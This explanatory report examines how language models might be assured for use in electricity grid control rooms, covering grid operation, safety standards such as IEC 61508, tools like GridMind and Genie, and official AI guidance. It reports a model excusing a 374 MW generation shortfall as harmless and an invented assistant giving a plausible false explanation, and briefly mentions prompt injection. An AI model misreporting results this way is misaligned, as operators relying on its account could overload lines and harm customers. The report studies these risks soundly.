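# Standards and Assurance for Large Language Models in Safety-Critical Power System Decisions

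## How grid decisions are made and what assurance means

Large language models are programs that generate text. Power companies and researchers are now using them in the control rooms of electricity grids, where a wrong decision can damage equipment, black out customers or injure people. Assurance means establishing with evidence that such a system is safe enough for its job before anyone relies on it. For control and protection equipment, assurance relies on standards and approval routes that have been used for decades. These routes depend on a component having a fixed specification and repeatable behaviour, and a language model fits that description poorly.

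Grid operation is a decision loop in which people or automated systems measure the grid's state, choose an action, carry it out and measure again. Many such loops run at once. The fastest finish before a person could notice anything, and the slowest take months. Which of these loops a language model is used in largely determines what its owner would have to prove.

### Limits and the single-loss rule

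The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives two reasons why grids are hard to operate. First, large amounts of electricity are expensive to store, so generators must produce it at the instant customers use it. Second, operators cannot steer electricity along a chosen path. Alternating current spreads over every available path between generators and customers, so switching one line changes the flow on others, sometimes in a neighbouring company's territory.

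Operators mainly watch frequency, voltage, and current. Frequency, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Voltage must stay within a band because it can collapse uncontrollably if it drops too far, and insulation fails if it climbs too far. The current in each line and transformer must stay below a thermal rating because a hot line stretches and sags. In August 2003, three sagging lines touched trees within a short time, and the blackout that followed spread from Ohio through eastern Canada to New York and New England.

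Because equipment fails without warning, the industry's central rule, the N-1 criterion, requires operators to run the grid so that it would stay within its emergency ratings and stability limits after the sudden loss of any one element, even the most important generator or line. After a loss, operators apply the criterion again to the weakened grid. According to FERC staff, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to normal limits and to a state that could survive the next-worst loss. Most areas keep enough margin for two simultaneous losses, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers.

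A grid that breaks the N-1 rule looks healthy, because the power stays on and no line is overloaded. The mistake becomes apparent only if the wrong element fails in the next few hours. An operator or a piece of software can make many such mistakes before one leads to an outage, so a record of uninterrupted supply is weak evidence of good decisions.

### Control layers by time scale

| Layer | Typical time | What acts |
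|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Tens of milliseconds | Relay and circuit breaker |
| Governors | Milliseconds to seconds | Speed controller on each generator |
| Automatic generation control | Signals every few seconds, balance restored in 1–10 minutes | Control-centre software |
| Dispatch | 5 minutes to an hour | Scheduling software under operator supervision |
| Operator action | Minutes to half an hour | People in the control room |
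| Outage planning | A day to a year ahead | Engineers and operators |

A short circuit can draw many times the normal current. Instrument transformers beside the line send measurements to a protection relay, which is now usually a small computer. The relay compares them with its settings and trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. On a high-voltage line, a modern relay typically takes one or two AC cycles to detect the fault, or 17 to 33 milliseconds at 60 hertz, and the breaker takes a few more cycles to open. Lightning and branches often cause only momentary faults, so many relays reclose the breaker after a preset delay and lock it open if the fault persists. Backup relays wait longer and disconnect a larger area if the main relay fails to clear the fault.

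When a large generator is lost, frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid. The spinning mass of the remaining machines slows the fall, and their governors add power within milliseconds to seconds, as described in NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards.) Governors stop the decline but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

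That is the task of automatic generation control (AGC), which recalculates at least every six seconds how far its own area is out of balance. The result is the area control error, ACE. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock time, the formula is:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flow of power out of the area in megawatts, and F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz. B, the bias, is a negative number giving the megawatts the area is expected to contribute for each tenth of a hertz of frequency deviation. In NERC's worked example, an area with a bias of −50 has bought 300 MW, is receiving 310 MW and measures 60.01 hertz. The flow term is −10 MW and the frequency term is −5 MW, so ACE is −10 − (−5) = −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high. AGC has moved generators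 for decades without a person approving each step, and it helps that an engineer can check its core calculation by hand.

Dispatch sets the generator output levels that automatic generation control (AGC) then corrects. Software searches for the cheapest combination of generators that meets expected demand without exceeding a network limit. North America's organised electricity markets do this about every five minutes, in addition to hourly and day-ahead schedules.

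### The control room

Most other control actions still pass through people, as Anderson, Kincic and colleagues report in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Operators monitor and switch remote equipment through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which collects measurements from substations, typically every two to six seconds, and carries commands back. SCADA combined with analysis software is called an energy management system (EMS). One EMS program, the state estimator, turns thousands of imperfect measurements into a single consistent picture of the grid. Another, contingency analysis, tests that picture against the N-1 rule by simulating the loss of one element at a time and calculating the resulting flows and voltages. One run for the western grid of North America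 may cover more than 9,000 cases.

In an example from Anderson and colleagues, one of three parallel lines is out of service and the other two each carry 70% of their thermal limit. If either tripped, the remaining line would have to carry the load of both. An experienced operator would mentally estimate that load at 140% of the limit, while contingency analysis puts it at 134.8%. Nothing is overloaded yet, but the operator has to act now. Operators also need to know the method's limits. It compares the steady states before and after an outage, assumes the grid moves safely between them, and generally does not simulate the further trips that would follow. When a case fails to solve, the cause may be an error in the computer model or a real risk of voltage collapse, and the operator usually phones an engineer to find out which.

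NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard numbered TOP-001-6, requires every transmission operator (the company running the high-voltage network in an area) to ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. Most utilities run an assessment every five minutes, which leaves time to fix a run that fails. When the grid exceeds a limit that guards against instability or cascading outages, operators must respond at once and usually have 15 minutes to bring it back within the limit. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) gives deadlines of five minutes for severe frequency deviations and 30 minutes for voltage limits.

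Operators first try free remedies, such as switching capacitors or adjusting voltage settings. They then change the output of generators, which costs money, and cut off customers only in an emergency. A major disturbance can set off thousands of alarms while operators are working to several of these deadlines. Cassiadoro and colleagues found staff consulting multiple procedures for a single event, some with conflicting instructions. Much of this material is text, which explains the interest in language models.

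Outage planning prevents some of these emergencies. Taking a line out for maintenance reduces the grid's margin, so engineers run contingency analysis on the next day's grid with the line removed. The reliability coordinator, which has authority over a whole region, can refuse or postpone the work. Before a violent storm in Ohio in June 2022, the coordinator cancelled 22 planned outages. The storm brought down dozens of lines, and operators still had to cut off 500 MW of demand to prevent a cascade.

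The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was too fast for manual control and of a kind that automatic load shedding could not stop. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation published by the association of European transmission operators, 24 seconds passed between the first of three large generation losses, at 12:32:57, and the separation of Spain from the French and Moroccan grids. High voltage tripped generators, and their loss pushed voltage higher still, with about 2,000 MW lost in the first 20 seconds. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but its operators connected them manually, and about 42% of their capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. Automatic load shedding did operate, but disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is already too high. Advice to the operators, from a person or a program, would have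 come too late in those 24 seconds, but it might have helped earlier, because voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30.

### Safety, reliability and security

Safety concerns harm to people and equipment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly when needed. Its general international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level. Reliability means continued supply, the subject of TOP-001-6 and its companion standards. These standards exist to make blackouts less likely; FERC staff remark that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts when it provided for mandatory reliability standards in 2005. Security means resistance to attack and has its own standards, such as IEC 62443 for industrial control systems and NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection rules. Power engineers also use "secure" in an older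 sense that concerns reliability, to describe a grid that satisfies the N-1 criterion.

These aims can conflict. TOP-001-6 requires companies to obey a transmission operator's instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A plant operator may therefore refuse an order that would help the grid but endanger a crew. Load shedding protects the grid by disconnecting customers, some of whom may depend on medical equipment. Cutting a remote connection keeps an intruder out but may also deprive the control room of measurements its operators need. Evidence gathered for one purpose is therefore of little use for another. For example, evidence that only authorised staff can access a utility's language model does not show whether following the model's advice would overload a transformer.

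### Language models and tool calls

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that its developers have fitted to very large amounts of text. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Separate software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. This procedure includes no power-flow calculation. How often the model is right about a grid depends on how likely its training and the text it is given make the correct answer.

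Some variation in the output is deliberate. The software normally picks the next token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab pointed out, in an article excerpted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), that answers to the same question can differ even at temperature 0.

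According to a passage of the same article quoted by Willison (2025), the main reason is the changing load on the server. The server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The order can affect the total because computers round. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model outputs, and everything after that token may then differ.

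Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, that keeps the arithmetic the same regardless of the batch. The average slowdown was about 34%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's own version. With a fixed seed for the random draws, the output repeats even above temperature 0. A utility that controls its own servers can therefore get the same answer to the same input every time, though that answer may be wrong. Repeatability does not guarantee how the model will respond when an alarm is worded differently or a load figure changes by one megawatt, because either change creates a new input.

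Models can also hand work to other programs through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, for example giving the name of a power-flow solver and the number of the line to remove. Conventional software runs the solver and returns the result as text, which the model uses to continue its response. Chen and Anderson (2025), in *Connecting Minds*, regard this combination of reading documents and calling computational software as the difference between language models and earlier AI for power systems, which worked on structured numerical data. The solver's arithmetic is as reliable as before, but the model chooses the solver, specifies the line and interprets the result, and an error in any of these steps can turn a correct calculation into wrong advice. A model can also use tool calls to change the grid itself if the software accepts commands such as opening a breaker.

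### Standards, certification and assurance, with a relay as the example

A standard is a published set of requirements, often with the tests that go with them. IEC 60255-151 is one for overcurrent relays, including a type that waits deliberately so that a device nearer the fault can trip first. One of its curves gives the waiting time in seconds as

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/I_s)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the measured current, I_s the threshold the engineer has set and TMS an adjustable multiplier. At ten times the threshold and a multiplier of 1, the relay must trip after 2.97 seconds, within a stated tolerance. A technician can inject the current, time the trip and compare. The formula supplies the correct answer for every other current on the curve too.

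Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that the relay meets such requirements. The maker may do this itself and sign a declaration, which European law generally allows for the electrical safety of such equipment. In certification, an independent body examines the evidence and issues a certificate.

Assurance is justified confidence that this relay, with these settings, will protect this line. It draws on the relay's certificate, the engineer's setting calculations, tests in the substation and maintenance records. The certificate is not enough by itself, because a certified relay can work exactly as designed and still disconnect a generator too early if its settings are unsuitable. In the Iberian investigation, ENTSO-E's panel found that many generators' protection settings departed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. An assurance case puts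 the whole argument in writing, with its evidence, for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case for a language model in a control room has no equivalent of the relay's curve to draw on, because no formula gives the right answer to every situation an operator might describe.

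## Choosing the model's place in the decision loop

A language model could look up a switching procedure or change a power station's output within the same decision loop. A lookup mistake may delay an operator by a few minutes, while a wrong change in output may overload a line. The table lists six possible roles, ordered roughly by consequence.

| Role | What a wrong output can cause | How soon |
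|---|---|---|
| Document search | Staff follow an outdated or irrelevant procedure | Minutes in an emergency, days or months in planning |
| Alarm summary | The operator overlooks the alarm that matters or chases a false one | Minutes |
| Choosing and running analyses | The solver works correctly on the wrong case, and a dangerous outage goes unstudied | Whenever that outage happens, perhaps hours or days later |
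| Recommending an action | The operator makes the overload worse or spends the available time on a useless remedy | Minutes |
| Preparing a command for approval | The same, plus errors in the command itself, such as the wrong breaker number | Seconds to minutes after approval |
| Closed-loop use | The grid changes before anyone has seen the error, and further errors may follow | Seconds to minutes |

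The first four roles are advisory. A person still has to enter a new setting or phone a power station, and may notice the model's mistake while doing so. When the model prepares the command, the person can catch a mistake only by checking the screen before approving the command. In closed-loop use, there is no such check. The roles are only roughly in order of risk, because the circumstances matter too. Missing the one important alarm in a storm can do more harm than wrongly switching a single capacitor on a quiet night.

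A tool can also take on a new role with little change to its software. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, shows a mock-up of SEA-IT, an alarm assistant from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, NREL). During a disturbance, the assistant prompts the operator with three yes-or-no questions about whether to restart a communications link, re-run a power-flow calculation and redispatch generation. An unnecessary redispatch would change the output of power stations, which is far more serious than running an unnecessary calculation. An owner who assessed this tool as an alarm summariser would have missed the redispatch prompt, its most consequential function.

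### Tools in service and in the laboratory

The clearest example of a language model in service is Genie, an outage-planning tool that OATI built for the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). CAISO runs most of California's high-voltage grid and is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. As reliability coordinator, it receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, according to Khuhro, an OATI executive, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Staff spend about 40 hours in total reviewing one day's outages. Khuhro reports that Genie is now in production. Each night it checks more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anomalies. It also answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and monitors critical outages as conditions change.

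Genie searches documents, does some analysis, and recommends next steps. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write for CAISO that these recommendations are advisory and operators make the final decision. They compare outage planning to airport security, where every entry needs checking because one error can have serious consequences. If Genie failed to flag a request with the wrong line or dates, the next day's studies could treat a disconnected line as available. Engineers would usually have hours to find the error, so outage planning is a sensible place to start.

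There is less evidence about Genie's accuracy than about its speed. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that in July 2025 CAISO's operators were testing Genie's four agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) one at a time because the vendor was worried about false outputs. The first measure of success was the time operators saved. Khuhro gives processing times but no rate of missed or false flags. When the audience at a 2026 industry panel asked how to test for missed events, the speakers recommended comparison with conventional methods and a human reviewer as a second line of defence. That reviewer gives little protection if the tool is fast because people no longer read the requests it passes.

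ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is more cautious about language models. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that the operator already uses to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, but lists language models only as potential aids for searching company knowledge, managing outages and supporting operators in real time. One suggested use is recommending load shedding in an emergency, which would be near the top of the advisory roles. But ERCOT warns that the models' probabilistic nature and the limited amount of text they can take in at once restrict their reliability in critical applications.

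Most of the other well-known systems are research projects. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept and prototype of the same name, developed at NREL. The operator asks a question, and the model combines it with live SCADA data and proposes remedies. A digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real grid, then tests each remedy and filters out those that would cause serious disruption. The operator chooses among the rest, and eGridGPT cannot carry them out itself.

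The published case study tested the language model on a much more modest task, matching equipment names in the real-time grid model with the names planners use for the same equipment. The language model took about a minute to do what takes several weeks by hand, and a simulation built on the result closely followed one from the real-time model. This is useful office work, but the study provides no evidence about recommendations during a disturbance.

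GridMind, an "early prototype" from Argonne National Laboratory for choosing and running analyses, connects language models to a conventional solver. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) used it to ask six models for the most critical lines in a standard test grid of 118 nodes. Five models named the same five lines and a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, replaced one of those lines with another and reported 165%. If all six studied the same grid and the same kind of overload, either the five models missed the worst case or GPT-5 Mini reported a false one.

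The solver was the same throughout, so the difference came from how each model used it. Jin and colleagues conclude that GridMind consistently gives correct solutions. Their tests support this better for optimal power flow, a least-cost dispatch calculation, than for critical lines. Every model succeeded at optimal power flow, and there was a reference answer for it but none for the critical lines. Newer models may well agree more often, but an engineer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software simulate every outage and giving the model the complete results.

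A check also failed in one of GridMind's logged demonstrations. Generation in a solved case must equal demand plus losses, and GridMind is designed to reject a solution with more than a tiny imbalance. In the demonstration, demand was 4,242 MW and generation only 3,868 MW, but the software scored the solution 7.2 out of 10 and passed it on. The model noted the gap of about 374 MW but suggested harmless causes, such as a reporting mismatch. It also rated the solution's convergence as good, and a busy operator might have read no further.

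Other projects differ mainly in how much they leave to the model:

- X-GridAgent, by Wen and Chen (2025), in *X-GridAgent*, turns questions in ordinary language into power-system analyses.
- GAIA is a model that Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *A large language model for advanced power dispatch*, trained further for adjusting and monitoring grid operation and for black start, the restarting of a grid after a total blackout.
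- Grid-Agent, by Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, looks for violations of grid limits and plans remedies, which brings it closest to closed-loop use. It tries them in an isolated simulator.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares several such systems by whether they verify results explicitly and stop safely when verification fails. It rates Grid-Agent's verification as partial and X-GridAgent's as implicit. In PowerGraph-LLM, the language model predicts the power-flow solution directly, without a solver or verification. Published experiments in which a model acts on a grid use simulations, including a Greek digital-twin experiment described in the section on limiting the model's actions.

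### The guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most direct official advice on where to put a model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It applies to all critical infrastructure and creates no legal duties.

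The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Sensors and other field devices are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, SCADA and operator displays at level 2, and site-wide supervision at level 3. Business networks occupy levels 4 and 5. According to the agencies, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from operational technology (OT). This describes common practice and does not forbid other arrangements. At level 3 the agencies also list AI that gives operators recommendations, without specifying the kind of model.

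Their warning about safety is much firmer. AI such as language models, they write, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The immediate reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, meaning that it produces plausible but false statements or data. Operators who act on such statements may damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. The agencies add several other risks:

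- A model can become less accurate as the plant or its data change, which engineers call drift.
- Its reasoning is hard to inspect, so faults are hard to diagnose and decisions hard to audit. Whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT is an open question.
- It may answer too slowly for a control process, especially if it runs in the cloud.
- False alarms distract operators, and long reliance on AI can erode the skills they need when it fails.
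- Attackers can manipulate the model or its data. One method is prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions from the attacker.
- AI makes the whole system more complex, and tighter links between automated actions raise the risk of cascading failure.

Much of the advice from CISA and its partners follows from these risks. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should test AI away from the live system, limit its control of equipment without a human in the loop, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Data should flow out of the OT network to the model, so that the model has no permanent connection into the network. Owners should also require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address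 ordinary business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

The agencies also want logs of what an AI system received and produced. But Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks few utilities could work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, or trace its actions and the reasons for them.

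It is debatable which control-room decisions the warning covers. In this guidance, "safety" always means functional safety. The warning would clearly cover a model that decided whether a protection relay should trip. Redispatching generation to relieve an overloaded line is normally a reliability decision, but an overloaded line can also heat up, sag towards the ground and kill someone. The agencies accept AI recommendations that humans review, so the guidance leaves room for advisory use. It is a strong argument against closed-loop use wherever an error could injure people or damage equipment.

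### The case for moving closer to operations

Supporters of using language models in control rooms argue that operators already have more to read and decide than they can manage. Choi and colleagues count 1,926 pages in NERC's standards alone, and operators must also follow regional rules and company procedures. In North America, the most serious emergency alerts, which signal an actual energy shortage, rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023. Control-room software dates from a time when power stations were predictable, and upgrading it can take years. Khuhro adds that many of today's operators have less experience than their predecessors.

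Kroposki goes further and argues that operators need help most in emergencies. Alarms can arrive at 1,000 an hour, and operators have to recognise the situation, recall a similar case, study possible remedies and act. A model that reads quickly could help with each step. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) consider transmission control rooms a natural place for AI because the rooms have a lot of data and people who can judge the results. They also call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

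Both funders and grid operators are showing interest in AI for grid operations. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools, including real-time support for operators (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, held a summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026. Le Xie, a PJM board member, urged the industry to adopt "responsible optimism" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

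These arguments establish that operators need help, but not that a language model can provide it safely. This is hardest to show for emergencies, because they are rare, which leaves few past examples for testing, and because operators then have the least time to check an answer. Conventional tools can also meet some of the need. Kroposki wants to automate outage studies to run 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, but contingency analysis already runs thousands of cases without a language model. The case for using a language model is stronger for work on text, such as finding the relevant procedure among thousands of pages. A model can do this during an emergency without proposing any action, and the operator can read the cited passage before relying on it.

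### An overloaded line

This invented example recurs in later sections. Two lines, A and B, carry power from the west of a region to a city in the east. Line A trips, and the flow on line B rises to 560 MW. Line B can carry 500 MW continuously and up to 600 MW for 30 minutes. An assistant built on a language model reads the alarms, runs a power-flow calculation and prepares a command to cut a western power station's output by 120 MW and raise an eastern station's by the same amount. If the operator approves, the EMS sends the new settings to both stations.

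In this grid, each megawatt moved from west to east takes 0.6 MW off line B. The proposal therefore lowers the flow by 0.6 × 120 = 72 MW, to 488 MW. The stations can change output by 10 MW a minute, so line B falls below 500 MW after ten minutes, when they have moved 100 MW. To meet the 30-minute limit, the operator has to approve by minute 20.

A hazard analysis asks how each function could fail and what would follow. Four failures matter most here.

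| Failure | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal | The assistant reverses the two stations, raising the western one and lowering the eastern one | Flow on line B passes 600 MW in under seven minutes and heads for 632 MW. The line may sag into a tree or trip, which would push its flow onto other lines |
| Late proposal | The correct command appears at minute 25 | Line B stays above 500 MW until minute 35, five minutes past its limit |
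| Omission | The assistant does not mention that, after the change, losing a third line would overload a transformer in the city | Nothing visible happens. If the third line trips hours later, the transformer may trip too and cut off customers |
| Plausible but false explanation | The assistant proposes moving only 60 MW and explains that cool weather has raised line B's continuous limit to 530 MW | Flow settles at 524 MW. The operator believes the problem is over, and line B stays overloaded after the 30 minutes |

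The wrong proposal is the easiest to catch, although it looks the most dangerous. A power-flow calculation would expose it before approval. If it were approved anyway, the operator would see the flow rising and have a few minutes to reverse the command. In closed-loop use, catching the error before the command was issued would depend entirely on other software.

The assistant's answer can arrive late even when the calculation is quick. GridMind's contingency runs took between 25 and 93 seconds, although on a far smaller grid than a real one, and a failed server or a long exchange of questions could add to the delay. The remedy is to set a time after which the operator stops waiting for the assistant. If the operator needs ten minutes to work out a solution without it, waiting beyond minute 10 puts the deadline at risk.

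An omission gives the operator nothing to question, so the protection has to come from a contingency analysis that runs on every proposal, whether or not the model initiates it. The false explanation is even harder to catch because it is partly reasonable: cool air does allow a line to carry more current, and some operators adjust limits for weather. An operator who checked only that 524 MW was below 530 MW would find no mistake. To find it, the operator has to take the limit from the EMS instead of the assistant's text, and a tired operator who has seen many correct proposals may not do that.

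## How safety-critical power software is approved today

A power station's shutdown system, a protection relay, a reactor's instrumentation and a control room's energy management system each have their own approval route, so no single certificate shows that power-system software is safe.

| Software | Main standards | Who accepts it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant safety systems | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 | Plant owner, with an independent assessor | Failure calculations, development records, tests of the complete function |
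| Protection relays | IEC 60255 series, IEC 61850 | The utility that installs them | Type tests, commissioning tests, periodic maintenance tests |
| Nuclear instrumentation | IEC 61513, IEC 60880, IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Nuclear regulator | Development records, analysis and tests, as part of the plant's licence |
| EMS and similar control-room software | Mainly the purchase contract | The utility that buys it | Acceptance tests, parallel running, simulator trials |

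A language model built into one of these systems would normally have to follow the same approval route, so its owner needs to know what kind of evidence counts for each route.

### Plant safety systems

IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic equipment, including software, that performs safety functions. IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries, which include refineries, chemical plants and non-nuclear power stations. Typical safety functions in a power station are cutting off a boiler's fuel when the flame goes out and stopping a turbine before it spins too fast.

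Before designing the system, engineers must use a hazard analysis to establish what the safety function has to do and a risk assessment to establish how reliable it has to be. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within one second. The required reliability depends on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often people open the cover, and in this example it is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2).

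To choose the safety integrity level (SIL), engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk that society tolerates. In an example from IEC (2022), an accident would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, which falls within SIL 1, lowers the frequency to about once in 800 years. Engineers without good figures can use a risk graph, a decision tree that converts ratings of factors such as severity and likelihood into a SIL.

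The standard has one scale for functions that act on demand, no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. It has another for functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a speed control that keeps a machine safe. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the on-demand figures, and a chart from the manufacturer PR electronics gives figures for both scales.

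| SIL | On demand: average probability of dangerous failure | Risk reduction factor | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour means one in about 11 years, and 10⁻⁹ means one in about 114,000 years. For a single system, no one may claim better than the lowest figures in the table.

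For hardware, engineers can calculate the failure probability. A shutdown valve may seize without anyone noticing until the next test, so on average the fault stays hidden for half the test interval. For a single valve the approximate formula is

PFD = λT / 2

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, λ the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.009, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the owner tests only every two years, it rises to about 0.018, and the same valve supports only SIL 1.

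Owners usually divide the necessary risk reduction among several layers of protection. As pressure rises in a process plant, the ordinary controller acts first, then an operator responding to an alarm, then an automatic shutdown system, and finally a mechanical device such as a relief valve. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects the shutdown system to be sufficiently independent of the controller, because a shared fault could disable both.

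### When an operator is part of the safety function

According to HSE, owners typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable. An owner who claims a rate below one in ten must treat the alarm system and the operator together as a safety-related system, usually at SIL 1 or 2. Each alarm then needs a simple written response that the operator has been trained to carry out.

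This rule can apply to tools that only give advice. Suppose a plant depends on an operator's response once every two years. If the operator fails one time in ten, the plant goes without that response about once in 20 years. The owner then installs a language-model assistant and claims that failures will fall to one in a hundred, or once in 200 years. Under HSE's guidance, that claim would make the assistant part of a safety-related system, even though a person still takes every action. IEC also lists decision-support tools as examples of safety-related systems if their wrong results affect safety.

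The owner could avoid this by claiming no safety benefit from the assistant. But bad advice may still cause more emergencies, and HSE expects owners to count the extra demands that failures of an ordinary control system place on the safety system. Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less have no SIL, but HSE still expects owners to assess and manage them, as set out in *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*.

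When one system performs several safety functions, the requirements for the highest SIL apply to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. Adding a language model to a shutdown controller would therefore be far harder to justify than running it on a separate computer that can only read the controller's data.

### How developers earn a SIL for software

Hardware can fail at random because it wears out, and engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of many similar valves. Software failures are systematic. A programming mistake exists in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) therefore considers it infeasible to measure software's failure probability directly. Some statisticians would not go that far, since one can estimate how often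 the triggering inputs will occur, but this position explains how the standard works.

Many of the mistakes that lead to control system incidents occur in the specification, before anyone writes code. IEC reports that HSE studied 34 such incidents and traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 20% to later changes. Testing a program against a faulty specification would not expose the specification's errors.

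IEC 61508 therefore regulates how developers work, through a lifecycle that runs from hazard analysis to decommissioning. For software, developers turn the safety requirements into an architecture, a detailed design and then code. They test each module alone, then the modules together, then the complete system against the original requirements. They check each stage against the one before and record which code and which test correspond to each requirement. Anyone who changes the software later has to analyse the effects and repeat the affected stages.

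Tables in the software part, IEC 61508-3, rate techniques for each stage and SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended or neutral. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must justify the choice. According to *AI at work* (2021), the tables rate AI that corrects faults as neutral at SIL 1.

Test coverage requirements tighten at higher SILs. Suppose a program should open a relief valve only if the pressure is high and the pressure sensor is healthy. Branch coverage requires one test in which the valve opens and one in which it stays shut. A tester could meet this by trying high and low pressure with a healthy sensor, and would miss a bug that made the program ignore the sensor's health. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition affects the result by itself. The tester then has to add a case with high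 pressure and a faulty sensor, which exposes the bug. The 2010 edition recommends the stricter criterion at SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes this approach as "production excellence", in which developers use increasingly rigorous techniques to reduce the chance of failure instead of measuring it. The link between the techniques and the failure figures is a convention. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition's general part, states that the probability of systematic failure usually cannot be quantified, but it allows developers to treat the target figure as achieved if they meet all the requirements, which are based on industrial experience and judgement. A SIL 3 label on software therefore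 does not mean that anyone has observed fewer than one failure in a thousand demands. The convention is reasonable for the kinds of program covered by that experience, but much less so for new kinds.

### Assessors, certificates and past use

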